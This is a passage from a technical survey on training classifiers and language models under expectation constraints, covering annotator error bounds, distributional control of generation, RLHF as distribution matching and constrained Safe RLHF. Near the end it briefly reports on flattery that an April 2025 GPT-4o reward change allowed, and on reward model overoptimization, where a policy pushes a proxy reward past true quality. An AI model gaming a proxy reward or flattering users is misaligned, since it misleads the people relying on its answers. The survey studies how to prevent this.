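Both the worst-case labelling and the random one ignore what the classifier has learned about the inputs. Agrawal and colleagues instead choose the consistent labelling that is closest to the classifier's current predictions. Let $S_j$ be the set of inputs that annotator $j$ labels, $g_j(x)$ its label for input $x$, and $p(y\mid x)$ the classifier's probability for label $y$. The method finds the distribution $q$ that solves

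$$\min_q\ \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p)\big]\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}\big[q(g_j(x)\mid x)\ \big|\ x\in S_j\big]\ \ge\ 1-\eta_j\ \text{ for every } j.$$

This is an expectation constraint whose constraint feature is 1 when the output differs from the annotator's label. The solution has the usual exponential form:

$$q(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p(y\mid x)\,\exp\Big(\sum_{j:\,g_j(x)=y}\lambda_j\Big).$$

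Annotator $j$'s label becomes more likely by a factor of $e^{\lambda_j}$ relative to any label that no annotator chose. An annotator has no effect where it abstains.

The annotator in the running example has $\eta=0.2$. If the classifier gives the annotator's verdicts an average probability of 0.6, the projection has to raise that average to 0.8. If all the cases are alike, the odds of the annotator's label must rise from 1.5 to 4, so $\lambda=\ln(4/1.5)\approx 0.98$. If the average is already 0.8 or more, $\lambda$ is zero and the annotator has no further influence.

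The multiplier depends on how the classifier's probabilities are distributed. Suppose it gives the annotator's label a probability of 0.9 in half the cases and 0.3 in the rest. The average is still 0.6, but now $\lambda\approx 1.37$, and the probabilities become 0.97 and 0.63. This changes the classifier's most probable label to the annotator's in every case where the two had differed. Confident disagreements are less likely to be reversed. At $\lambda=0.98$, for example, the probability of an annotator's label rises only from 1% to 2.6%.

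To find the multipliers, Agrawal and colleagues use Newton's method, which repeatedly corrects an estimate using the slope of the function. Starting from zero, the first correction is

$$\lambda_j=\ln\left(1+\frac{\max(0,\;1-\eta_j-\bar p_j)}{\overline{p_j(1-p_j)}}\right),$$

where $p_j$ is the classifier's probability for annotator $j$'s label and the bars denote averages over $S_j$. In the example with identical cases, this gives $\ln(1+0.2/0.24)\approx 0.61$, which raises agreement to 73%. Two more corrections bring $\lambda$ to 0.90 and then 0.98.

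In practice, the method makes only the first correction, for all annotators at once, and leaves the rest to the training loop:

1. Compute the classifier's probabilities for the unlabelled inputs.
2. Compute each $\lambda_j$ from the formula above.
3. Tilt the probabilities towards the annotators' labels to get soft labels.
4. Move the classifier one small step towards the soft labels, with a penalty on large weights, and start again.

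Once every annotator's bound holds, all the multipliers are zero and the soft labels equal the classifier's predictions. Then only the penalty on large weights affects training, and it simplifies the classifier until the classifier violates a bound again. Training should therefore settle near the simplest classifier that meets the bounds.

The shortcut gives less protection against copied labels than the exact projection. If ten annotators gave identical labels, the exact projection would divide the total multiplier of 0.98 among them, and the soft labels would agree with the annotators 80% of the time. The shortcut calculates each multiplier as if the other annotators didn't exist, so the total rises to 6.1 and the agreement to 99.8%. Small training steps limit this error, because the multipliers return to zero as soon as the classifier's own agreement reaches 80%.

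The shifts add up from round to round, as they can in posterior regularization, so the error bound alone determines how much weight the method gives the annotator.

### Copying the annotator also satisfies the bound

The constraint is one-sided. It allows the classifier to disagree with the annotator in up to 20% of cases, but a classifier that copies every label also satisfies it.

The projection itself can also cause copying. In the example with identical cases, $q$ gives the annotator's label a probability of 0.8 every time. On average, this looks like disagreement in a fifth of the cases, but when the classifier has to output a single label, it always outputs the annotator's.

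Agrawal and colleagues also tried constraining the classifier's chosen labels instead of its probabilities. That version still permits copying, requires solving a large linear programme at each step, and was less accurate on seven of the eight datasets they tested.

An interval like An and Dasgupta's rules out full copying because it also sets an upper limit on agreement. The upper limit can matter even when no classifier copies anything. In their 22-case example, one-sided bounds give the second annotator a weight of zero and the first annotator's label a probability of 73% throughout, which misses the difference between 71% and 75%. But we can infer from an upper limit only that some labels are wrong, not which ones.

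Conflicts between annotators can help locate their errors. Suppose that one rule labels 100 messages as spam and another labels 100 messages as not spam, with 40 messages in common. Each rule is wrong on at most 20% of the messages it labels, so the two can make at most 40 errors in total. One rule must be wrong about each shared message, so the conflicts account for all 40 errors. The labels on the other 120 messages must therefore be correct, and any classifier that meets the bounds must match them.

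Agrawal and colleagues prove a general version of this result. With a single annotator, the classifier's error rate on the labelled inputs can be as high as $\eta_j$ plus the annotator's true error rate, or 40% if both are 20%. In the spam example, applying that limit to each rule separately would allow 80 errors among the 160 messages. Accounting for the conflicts reduces the maximum to 40.

The constraints don't cover inputs that no annotator labels. For these, Agrawal and colleagues' guarantee also requires that similar inputs tend to have the same label, and that the labelled inputs resemble the unlabelled ones.

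### Results on eight datasets

Agrawal and colleagues tested the method on eight text-classification datasets from WRENCH, a benchmark for learning from unreliable annotators. Each dataset has 5 to 164 annotators, mostly simple rules. On average, a rule labels 1% to 24% of the inputs, depending on the dataset.

The benchmark doesn't supply error bounds, so the researchers estimated them from 100 labelled examples. If an annotator got $k$ of the $n$ examples it labelled wrong, they set

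$$\eta_j=\frac{k+1}{n+3}.$$

An annotator that labelled none of the examples gets a bound of 33%. One right label lowers it to 25%, and one wrong label raises it to 50%. The bound is only a best guess, and the true error rate may well be higher. If an annotator gets two of ten labels wrong, the formula gives 23%, while the 95% interval that An and Dasgupta use would run from 6% to 51%.

The table shows percentage accuracy on new cases. All the methods used the 100 labelled examples to choose training settings, and the third column is for a classifier trained only on those examples.

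| Dataset | Majority vote | Snorkel | 100 labels only | Error bounds from 100 labels | Error bounds from all training labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bioresponse | 56.4 | 63.4 | 64.2 | 62.6 | 64.8 |
| CDR | 68.4 | 61.2 | 59.9 | 67.9 | 69.1 |
| Chemprot | 52.6 | 41.8 | 35.9 | 53.3 | 55.6 |
| IMDB | 75.7 | 71.3 | 64.3 | 72.5 | 74.8 |
| SemEval | 65.3 | 59.2 | 59.6 | 79.4 | 77.3 |
| TREC | 37.3 | 33.4 | 52.1 | 63.1 | 66.3 |
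| Yelp | 69.1 | 71.8 | 73.4 | 75.3 | 78.3 |
| YouTube | 82.2 | 76.8 | 80.9 | 90.2 | 88.0 |

Among the nine methods and variants in the full comparison, the constrained classifier with bounds from 100 labels had an average rank of 4.1, compared with 5.8 for majority vote and 7.8 for Snorkel. Majority vote won on the CDR dataset on chemicals and diseases, and on the IMDB film reviews, where it beat even the version with more accurate bounds. Snorkel won on Bioresponse.

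The largest gains came on SemEval and TREC, which have many rules that each label very few inputs. On SemEval, 100 labelled examples include about one case per rule, so most of the bounds must have been crude. A single bound for all annotators, tuned on the same 100 examples, also did fairly well, with an average rank of 4.6. True labels still provide a lot of information that error rates don't. Training on all of them was much better than any of these methods, with an average accuracy of 80.5%, compared with 70.5% for bounds from 100 labels.

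### Contradictory and false bounds

Agrawal and colleagues tested how much wrong bounds matter by adding random errors to the bounds they had estimated from all the training labels. The errors ranged up to 50 percentage points in either direction. Accuracy declined gradually as the errors grew, and the researchers describe the method as quite robust.

The worked case suggests why. The table shows the multiplier when the classifier gives the annotator's label a probability of 0.6 in every case.

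| Assumed error bound | Exact multiplier | After one correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | unlimited | 0.98 |
| 10% | 1.79 | 0.81 |
| 20% | 0.98 | 0.61 |
| 30% | 0.44 | 0.35 |
| 40% or more | 0 | 0 |

A bound that is much too loose removes the annotator's influence, which wastes its information but does no direct harm. A bound that is too tight pushes the classifier towards copying, although the single correction keeps each push moderate. The researchers' errors were random, making some bounds too tight and others too loose, so the test doesn't show what happens when a developer is too optimistic about every annotator at once.

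Arachie and Huang's 2020 experiments on text datasets come closer to that situation, because they assumed that every annotator was wrong only 1% of the time. This was probably far too low for the IMDB film reviews, where a majority vote of the same annotators was right on only 70% of the training cases. The resulting classifier still labelled 74.0% of new reviews correctly, against 72.4% for one trained on the majority vote.

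Bounds that are too tight can also contradict one another. Suppose two annotators judge the same 100 answers and disagree about 50 of them. At least one annotator is wrong about each of those 50, so they make at least 50 errors between them. An error bound of 20% for each annotator allows only 40 errors in total, so no labelling can satisfy both bounds.

The methods respond to such a contradiction in different ways:

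- In An and Dasgupta's game, the adversary has no labelling to choose from, so there is no solution. Their guarantee avoids this by requiring every interval to contain the true rate. That is a strong requirement with many annotators: one of their datasets has 73, and about four of 73 intervals at 95% confidence would be expected to miss.
- In Agrawal and colleagues' exact projection, both multipliers grow without limit. Their single correction keeps the multipliers finite, so training reaches a compromise instead.
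- Arachie and Huang's squared penalty divides the violation evenly, giving each annotator 25 errors instead of 20.

A price on violations, as in posterior regularization, would also keep the multipliers finite.

Contradictions are useful because a developer can find them without any true labels. In the example above, the developer would expose the false bounds by comparing the annotators' rate of disagreement with the maximum rate their bounds allow. But when several annotators make the same mistakes, as the judge models that Hossain and colleagues tested often did, they rarely disagree, and their bounds can all be too low without any contradiction. If an annotator is wrong in 30% of cases and the developer sets $\eta=0.2$, the constraint excludes the correct labelling, and any classifier that satisfies it must be wrong in at least 10% of cases.

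## Constraining what a language model says on average

So far, the constraints have described outputs that exist but nobody has seen, such as the true labels of a set of messages. A developer can also constrain the text that a language model generates. A constraint such as "half of the biographies should be about women" expresses what the developer wants, and the distribution to project is now the policy itself. Nobody can add up the probabilities of all possible texts, so the developer has to estimate the averages from samples.

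### Generation with distributional control

Khalifa, Elsahar and Dymetman (2020), in *A Distributional Approach to Controlled Text Generation*, set target averages for GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. They gave each constraint feature $\phi_i$ a target $\mu_i$ and looked for the closest distribution to the reference model that meets every target:

$$p^*=\arg\min_p\ \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_p[\phi_i]=\mu_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

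For a yes-or-no feature, a target of 1 applies to every single text, while a target of 0.5 constrains only the mix. The solution is again an exponential projection:

$$p^*(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y)\Big).$$

The sign of $\lambda$ is reversed from earlier sections, so a positive multiplier makes a feature more common. Multipliers can also be negative, because the targets are exact values rather than upper limits. According to *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints* (2025), a solution of this form requires the target to lie strictly inside the range of possible averages. A target of exactly 0% or 100% would need an infinite multiplier. When all the targets are of this kind, Khalifa and colleagues give zero probability to texts that don't meet them.

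They find the multipliers by importance sampling, which estimates averages under $p^*$ without drawing any text from it:

1. Draw a large sample of texts $y_1,\dots,y_N$ from the reference model.
2. Give each text the weight $w_j=\exp(\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i(y_j))$.
3. Estimate each feature's average under $p^*$ as $\sum_j w_j\phi_i(y_j)\big/\sum_j w_j$.
4. Adjust the multipliers until these estimates are close to the targets.

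Suppose 7.4% of the reference model's biographies are about women and the target is 50%. Each of those biographies then needs a weight of 12.5, so $\lambda=\ln 12.5\approx 2.53$, and $p^*$ lies 0.65 nats from the reference model. The estimate becomes unreliable for rare features. If 1.5% of biographies are about scientists, the estimate for that feature depends on only about 15 biographies in a sample of 1,000.

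The formula gives the relative probability of any two texts, but it doesn't generate new ones. Khalifa and colleagues therefore train a policy to imitate $p^*$. They sample texts from a proposal model, weight each text by how much more likely it is under $p^*$ than under the proposal, and train the policy on the weighted texts. The proposal starts as the reference model. Whenever the policy gets closer to $p^*$ than the current proposal, the policy replaces it, so later samples contain more of the wanted texts.

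The main test used a version of GPT-2 that they had fine-tuned on Wikipedia biographies.

| Experiment | Feature | Before | After | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One constraint | About a woman | 7.4% | 36.7% | 50% |
| Four constraints | Science | 1.5% | 20.1% | 40% |
| | Art | 10.9% | 31.6% | 40% |
| | Sports | 19.5% | 11.9% | 10% |
| | Business | 10.9% | 10.2% | 10% |
| Only scientists, half of them women | Science | 1.2% | 74.7% | 100% |
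| | About a woman | 7.4% | 28.8% | 50% |

Every rate moved in the right direction, but those that had to rise most ended well below their targets. Part of the gap may come from the multipliers. Khalifa and colleagues stopped adjusting them once the squared error was below 0.01, which for a single constraint would accept a rate of 40% when the target was 50%. The rest comes from the policy not matching $p^*$, and they describe training it to do so as the harder part of the problem.

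Constraining one feature also changes others. As a multiplier rises, the average of any other property changes at a rate equal to that property's covariance with the constraint feature (*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment*, 2025). In the running example, increasing the pressure against flags from zero to 0.1 lowers the flag rate by 2.4 percentage points and the share of bad answers by 1.5 points. If flagged answers also tended to be long, the average length would fall too.

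### The same solution from a reward

Preference training maximises $\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$. In *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models*, Korbak, Dymetman and colleagues (2022) prove that the solution has the same form as the projection. Define

$$p_r(y)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}.$$

The distance from a policy to this distribution is

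$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p_r)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}-\frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big]+\ln Z=\ln Z-\frac1\beta\Big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\Big).$$

Since $Z$ doesn't depend on the policy, the policy with the highest penalised reward is the one closest to $p_r$. If the reward is $r=\beta\sum_i\lambda_i\phi_i$, then $p_r$ equals the $p^*$ of distributional control.

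With a reward, the developer therefore chooses the deduction per flag and finds out the flag rate afterwards, whereas with a constraint the developer chooses a limit on the flag rate and the method finds the deduction needed to meet it. In the running example with $\beta=0.1$, a deduction of 0.179 per flag has the same solution as a 10% bound on the flag rate. If the annotator malfunctions and flags 90% of the reference model's answers, the same deduction lowers the flag rate only to 60%, while the bound still forces it to 10%, with a multiplier of 4.39.

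With a KL penalty, a reward can express a target such as 50% women. A theorem by Korbak and colleagues shows that a reward of $2.53\beta$ for biographies of women gives exactly 50%. They write that a reward can't express such a target because it scores one text at a time, but this is true only without the penalty, when any positive reward for these biographies would push their share towards 100%. However, the reward formulation provides no way to find the number 2.53, which changes whenever the reference model does.

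Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, concludes that RLHF is a special case of distribution matching. Distribution matching lets the developer choose any target distribution and reverse the direction of the KL divergence. RLHF minimises $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p^*)$, which mainly penalises a policy for producing texts that are rare under the target. Distributional control minimises $\mathrm{KL}(p^*\,\|\,\pi)$, which penalises it for leaving out texts that the target includes. The direction makes no difference if the policy can match the target exactly, but it can matter a lot when training falls short of that.

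In one experiment, Khalifa and colleagues set the constraint that a classifier should rate every text as very positive. They trained one policy with $\phi$ as the reward and a KL penalty, then drew 10,000 texts from it. One sentence, which thanked readers for supporting journalism, appeared 4,418 times, and another appeared 3,560 times. The theoretical optimum keeps the reference model's relative probabilities among all the positive texts, so training must have ended far from it. When they used the unnormalised probability of a text under $p^*$ as the reward, without a penalty, all 10,000 texts were the journalism sentence. A policy maximises that reward by producing only the most likely text, whereas matching $p^*$ requires it to produce all the texts in the distribution.

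Reinforcement learning and distributional control are so similar that techniques carry over. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts the average reward from each reward to make training less noisy, and Korbak and colleagues did the same for distributional control. In one test, every text was supposed to contain the word "amazing". With batches of 256 texts, the improved version got the word into half of the texts after a million samples, and the original version never reached half.

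*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, by Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), treats the reference model as a prior belief and the reward as evidence. This separates two kinds of failure. The target distribution may not capture what people want, or the policy may not match the target. The repeated sentences are the second kind. An unreliable annotator corrupts the target, so better training only brings the policy closer to the wrong distribution. In several human feedback studies cited in the paper, annotators agreed with one another, or with the researchers, only 63–77% of the time.

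### Posterior regularization as reinforcement learning

Hu, Yang and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Generative Models with Learnable Knowledge Constraints*, had already connected posterior regularization with reinforcement learning. In their version, the projection step minimises

$$\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)-\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_q[f],$$

where $f$ is high for outputs that fit the developer's knowledge. One family of reinforcement learning algorithms uses the same formula to keep each new policy close to the previous one. The current model corresponds to the old policy, $f$ to the reward and $q$ to the new policy. Refitting the model corresponds to training the policy on samples from $q$.

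The match is exact because this version has a fixed weight $\alpha$ and no bound. The shifts also add up from round to round in this version. RLHF avoids this by measuring the distance from a fixed reference model.

Hu and colleagues used the connection to learn the parts of a constraint that a developer can't write down. For example, a generated picture of a person in a new pose should have the right body parts in the right places, but checking this requires software that recognises body parts. Training that software to score the model's own pictures highly would lead it to score bad pictures highly too. Hu and colleagues instead borrowed a method that infers rewards from examples of good behaviour. The method raises $f$ on real pictures and lowers it on generated ones until $q$ resembles the real data. A developer could use the same method to correct a biased annotator, but only with a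 supply of outputs known to be good.

Hu and Xing later extended this into what they call a standard equation:

$$\min_{q,\theta,\xi}\ -\alpha H(q)+\beta D(q,p_\theta)+U(\xi)\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad -\mathbb{E}_q[f_k]\le\xi_k\ \text{ for every } k.$$

Here $H$ is entropy, $D$ is a measure of distance, and $U$ is the penalty on the slack $\xi$. Labelled data, rules and rewards all enter as functions $f_k$. If the penalty is the sum of the slacks and $D$ is cross-entropy, then $q$ is proportional to $p_\theta^{\beta/\alpha}e^{f/\alpha}$, where $f$ is the sum of the $f_k$. Hu and Xing call $q$ the teacher and $p_\theta$ the student that learns from it.

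The equation acts as a constraint rather than a reward only if the slack can't go below zero. Take $f=b-\phi$, so that the slack is the amount by which the flag rate exceeds the bound. With the slack limited to zero or more, the penalty stops falling once the model meets the bound. If the slack can be negative, every further reduction in flags lowers the penalty by the same amount, as a fixed reward would.

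### Matching the features of real text

A developer doesn't have to choose the target averages by hand. Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, take them from real text. For each prompt $c$, training reduces the squared gap between the average features of the model's continuations and those of the real ones:

$$\mathbb{E}_c\,\big\|\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim\pi}[\phi(c,\hat y)]-\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\text{data}}[\phi(c,y)]\,\big\|^2.$$

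The features are internal activations from a frozen copy of the model, recorded a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers. One real continuation per prompt is enough, because using it in place of the true average adds only the variation of real text to the loss, and that variation doesn't depend on the policy.

The policy writes $n$ continuations of each prompt, and continuation $j$ earns the reward

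$$r_j=2\,\phi(\hat y_j)\cdot\Big(\phi(y)-\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k\ne j}\phi(\hat y_k)\Big).$$

Suppose the only feature is whether an annotator flags the text. If the real continuation is unflagged and half of the model's other continuations are flagged, a flagged continuation gets a reward of −1 and an unflagged one gets 0. The method uses the squared penalty from generalized expectation criteria and applies it to thousands of features at once. Adding a KL penalty makes the solution an exponential projection with one multiplier per feature, but the experiments did not use a KL penalty.

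The table gives each method's best results for a 1.5-billion-parameter model after training on programming questions. The reinforcement learning baseline rewarded code that passed unit tests. Cross-entropy measures how badly a model predicts real text.

| Method | Solved at first try | Solved within 16 tries | Cross-entropy | Feature gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 | 0.361 |
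| Supervised training | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Feature matching | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 | 0.258 |

Feature matching, which didn't run any tests, solved slightly more problems than reinforcement learning. It also improved the prediction of real text, while reinforcement learning made it much worse. But when the models sampled a single answer at random, reinforcement learning after a round of supervised training solved 52.9% of problems, against 51.0% for feature matching. On raw code without tests, where reinforcement learning that relies on tests isn't possible, feature matching solved 54.8% at the first try and supervised training 50.4%. The largest model had 7 billion parameters, and the continuations used in training were only eight tokens long, or a few words each.

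Taking the target from real text helps when the features are unreliable, because the same features score both the model's text and the real text, and errors that affect both equally cancel out. An annotator that wrongly flags 10% of good answers would also flag 10% of the real ones, so the target would become 10% without anyone having to know the error rate. The cancellation fails if the annotator makes different mistakes on the model's text than on real text. However, Jelassi and colleagues found that using a feature network with random weights hurt the results only modestly.

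### Target rates in 2026

Two papers from September 2026 use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train language models to meet target rates. This reinforcement learning algorithm samples a group of answers to each prompt and raises the probability of those that score above the group's average. The natural score for a target distribution is how closely the whole group matches it, but then every answer gets the same score, so none is above average and the model learns nothing.

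Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Sample What You Say*, solve this by scoring each answer according to how over- or under-represented it is:

$$A_i=2\big(q(x_i)-\hat p_{-i}(x_i)\big).$$

Here $q(x_i)$ is the target probability of answer $x_i$, and $\hat p_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share among the other answers in the group. The share leaves out the answer itself because counting it would push the policy towards fewer distinct answers.

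The model tested had 1.5 billion parameters and could usually name a distribution correctly but not sample from it. Asked to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time, it gave heads a probability of 67.8%. Training with the new method lowered this to 4.1%. On types of distribution that the model hadn't seen in training, the median error fell from 0.589 to 0.376, where 0 is as good as a perfect sampler. Supervised training on the target probabilities reduced the median error to 0.406, but it also lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 51% to 28%. With the new method, the model scored 53% on that test.

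The size of each correction mattered for rare outcomes. A simpler version signalled only whether an answer was too common or too rare. With groups of 64, it would let an outcome with a target of 0.1% settle at about 1.1%. A developer trying to make a rare kind of bad answer even rarer would have the same problem.

*Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models* (2026) uses supervised training for the same purpose. One version trains on the correct probabilities for each next token. Another trains on answers drawn from the target distribution and takes about ten times as many updates.

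*MaD-RL* (Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues, 2026) combines a target distribution over categories with a reward for correct answers. It derives a reward from each of four measures of distance between the target $P^*$ and the policy's current distribution $P$. For the running example with a 10% target, the last two columns use these formulas to show how much lower the reward is for a flagged answer than for an unflagged one, before GRPO rescales the rewards.

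| Distance | Reward for an answer in category $z$ | Gap when 40% are flagged | Gap when 90% are flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared | $P^*(z)-P(z)$ | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\Vert\,P)$ | $P^*(z)/P(z)-1$ | 1.25 | 8.9 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(P\,\Vert\,P^*)$ | $\ln P^*(z)-\ln P(z)$ | 1.79 | 4.39 |
| Jensen–Shannon | $\tfrac12\ln\frac{P^*(z)+P(z)}{2P(z)}$ | 0.35 | 1.10 |

All four methods apply more pressure to the model when the annotator flags more, so a faulty annotator gains influence. None has the adjustable cap that a linear penalty on violations provides.

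In the main experiments, a model with 4 billion parameters solved mathematics problems in five languages, or programming problems in five programming languages. The target was either an equal share for each language or a third each for three of them. When trained only for correct answers, the model drifted from an almost even mix towards Chinese on one set of mathematics problems and towards Spanish on another. With unequal targets, the KL and Jensen–Shannon rewards brought the mix closer to the target than the squared reward did.

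Small groups limit the precision of such methods. With 16 answers per prompt, as in these experiments, the estimated share of a category has a standard error of 10 percentage points when its true share is 20%. A category that doesn't appear in the group can't earn any reward, so Kulkarni and colleagues first trained the model to use all five languages. They also set the target for each prompt separately. A 10% limit on flags across all prompts is looser, because difficult prompts can exceed 10% if easy ones stay below it.

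### Clean classifiers and unreliable ones

These experiments provide little evidence about unreliable annotators. Arabi and colleagues used a program that identifies which outcome the model chose from a fixed list, and Kulkarni and colleagues used a fixed rule that assigns each answer to a category. Khalifa and colleagues came closer to testing unreliable annotators by using word lists and small classifiers whose mistakes could matter. But they measured success with the same features they had trained on, so any mistakes would not show up in the reported rates.

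Errors are especially damaging when the wanted feature is rare. Suppose a classifier correctly flags 90% of biographies of women but also wrongly flags 5% of other texts. If it flags 7.4% of the reference model's texts, only 2.8% of all the texts are about women, and about two thirds of the flagged texts are mistakes. Projecting to a measured rate of 50% raises the probability of correctly and wrongly flagged texts by the same factor, so the true share would rise to only 17%. Even a target of 100% would raise it to only 34%.

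A direct test would add a known amount of error to an annotator's labels, train a policy to a target rate and then measure the true rate. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) does something similar for reward models. Before fitting them, it flips preferences about job candidates that go against gender stereotypes, with a set probability. Flipping a classifier's flags in the same way would show how much annotator error is tolerable when training to a target rate.

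## Fixed reward weights compared with thresholds

A developer usually wants more than one thing from a model, such as answers that are helpful and that a detector of bad answers rarely flags. If separate annotators or reward models score the two qualities, training has to combine the scores. Reward mixing adds them up with a fixed weight $w$. Constrained RLHF maximises one score while keeping the average of the other below a threshold $b$. Papers on constrained RLHF call the second score a cost, written $c$, but it is a constraint feature like any other. Reward mixing solves

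$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-w\,\mathbb{E}_\pi[c],$$

and constrained RLHF solves

$$\max_\pi\ \mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\le b.$$

### The weight that matches a threshold

To solve the constrained problem, we attach a multiplier $\lambda\ge 0$ to the constraint and form the Lagrangian:

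$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]-b\big).$$

The term $\lambda b$ doesn't depend on the policy. For any fixed $\lambda$, the best policy is therefore the one that reward mixing finds with $w=\lambda$:

$$\pi_\lambda(y)\ \propto\ \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\Big(\frac{r(y)-\lambda c(y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

Suppose that the average cost under $\pi_\lambda$ is exactly $b$, and write $F(\pi)$ for the reward minus the KL penalty. Because $\pi_\lambda$ maximises $F(\pi)-\lambda\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]$, every other policy satisfies

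$$F(\pi)\le F(\pi_\lambda)-\lambda\big(b-\mathbb{E}_\pi[c]\big).$$

If $\pi$ meets the bound, the bracketed term is zero or more, so $F(\pi)$ can't exceed $F(\pi_\lambda)$. This means $\pi_\lambda$ also solves the constrained problem. Reward mixing can therefore produce the same model as a threshold if the developer picks the right weight.

As with the target of 50% women, this works only because of the KL penalty. Without it, if every flagged answer earned the same extra reward, a fixed weight would push the flag rate to 0% or 100%, or leave it undetermined.

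### What happens when the starting point changes

The running example uses $\beta=1$ and no other reward, so a weight of $\ln 6$ divides the odds of a flagged answer by six. The table applies this weight and a 10% threshold to reference models with different flag rates.

| Flag rate before training | Fixed weight of ln 6 | Threshold of 10% | Multiplier under the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 10% | 10% | 1.79 |
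| 80% | 40% | 10% | 3.58 |
| 5% | 0.9% | 5% | 0 |

The methods agree only in the first row, for which we chose the weight. When the model starts at 5%, the annotator already flags it less often than the developer expected it to flag a perfect model. The threshold therefore leaves the model unchanged, but the fixed weight still removes most of the flagged answers, which may well be good ones.

The second row is harder to judge. The threshold doubles the multiplier, which is right if the model has become worse. But an annotator that flags 70% of bad answers and 10% of good ones can't flag more than 70% of any model's answers, so a rate of 80% means that the annotator's error rates have changed. In that case, the fixed weight does less damage.

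A fixed weight also stops giving the intended result when another reward changes. If the developer adds a helpfulness reward that scores flagged answers one unit higher, the weight of $\ln 6$ lowers the 40% rate only to 23%. A threshold would raise the multiplier to 2.79 and keep the rate at 10%. Something similar may have happened in the GPT-4o update of April 2025, where a new reward weakened the one that had limited flattery.

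### Dual updates in Safe RLHF

Nobody knows the right multiplier before training, so the usual algorithms learn it along with the policy. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach for helpful and harmless answers. Crowdworkers ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each answer as safe or unsafe. The researchers trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on both the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The labels placed the boundary between safe and unsafe answers at a cost of zero.

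Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Since reinforcement learning can't easily enforce that, the researchers limited the average cost instead. Training repeats four steps:

1. Sample answers from the policy and score them with both models.
2. Update a moving average of the cost, and compute its excess over the threshold, $J_C$.
3. Move the policy a small step towards higher $r-\lambda c$, with a KL penalty.
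4. Update the multiplier by $\ln\lambda\leftarrow\ln\lambda+\alpha\lambda J_C$, where $\alpha$ is a step size.

With $\alpha=0.04$, an excess of 2 raises the multiplier by about 8% when $\lambda=1$, but by only 0.8% when $\lambda=0.1$. The penalty is therefore slow to return after a long period of low costs. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) applies the same rule to multimodal models, which handle more than text.

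The way Dai and colleagues combine the terms also determines how far the cost model can move the policy. They divide the whole objective by $1+\lambda$ and split the KL penalty equally between reward and cost. Leaving aside a supervised loss that they add, the policy maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\frac{r-\lambda c}{1+\lambda}\Big]-\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

In the exact solution, one extra unit of cost lowers an answer's log-odds by $2\lambda/\big(\beta(1+\lambda)\big)$, which stays below $2/\beta$. At the paper's setting of $\beta=0.1$, that limit is 20, and the shift is already 10 when $\lambda=1$. Raising $\lambda$ further can at most double that shift, and mainly shrinks the weight of helpfulness, $1/(1+\lambda)$, towards zero. A limit of 20 is far too loose to protect against a bad cost model, and the shifts can add up over several rounds of training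 because each round measures the KL divergence from the previous round's model.

The researchers trained Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, for three rounds. Crowdworkers judged 53.1% of the original model's answers to be harmful, and 2.5% of the final model's. The constraint was only one cause of this drop, because from the second round on the researchers also attacked the model to find prompts on which it failed and added those prompts to the training data.

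Dai and colleagues' comparison with reward mixing is more informative. They tried seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 and had GPT-4 compare the answers. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 did better, but not as well as the learned multiplier. According to the derivation above, some fixed weight should lead to the same solution, so either the right weight fell between those they tried, or changing the weight during training helped the policy get closer to the solution.

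### Thresholds where a reward stops tracking quality

Thresholds can also limit how far training pushes a reward that the developer wants to increase. A reward model is only a proxy for people's judgements. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) describes how optimising this proxy too far can reduce the true quality it stands for. *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF* (Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues, 2023) uses the reward value at which this decline starts, called the proxy point, as a threshold.

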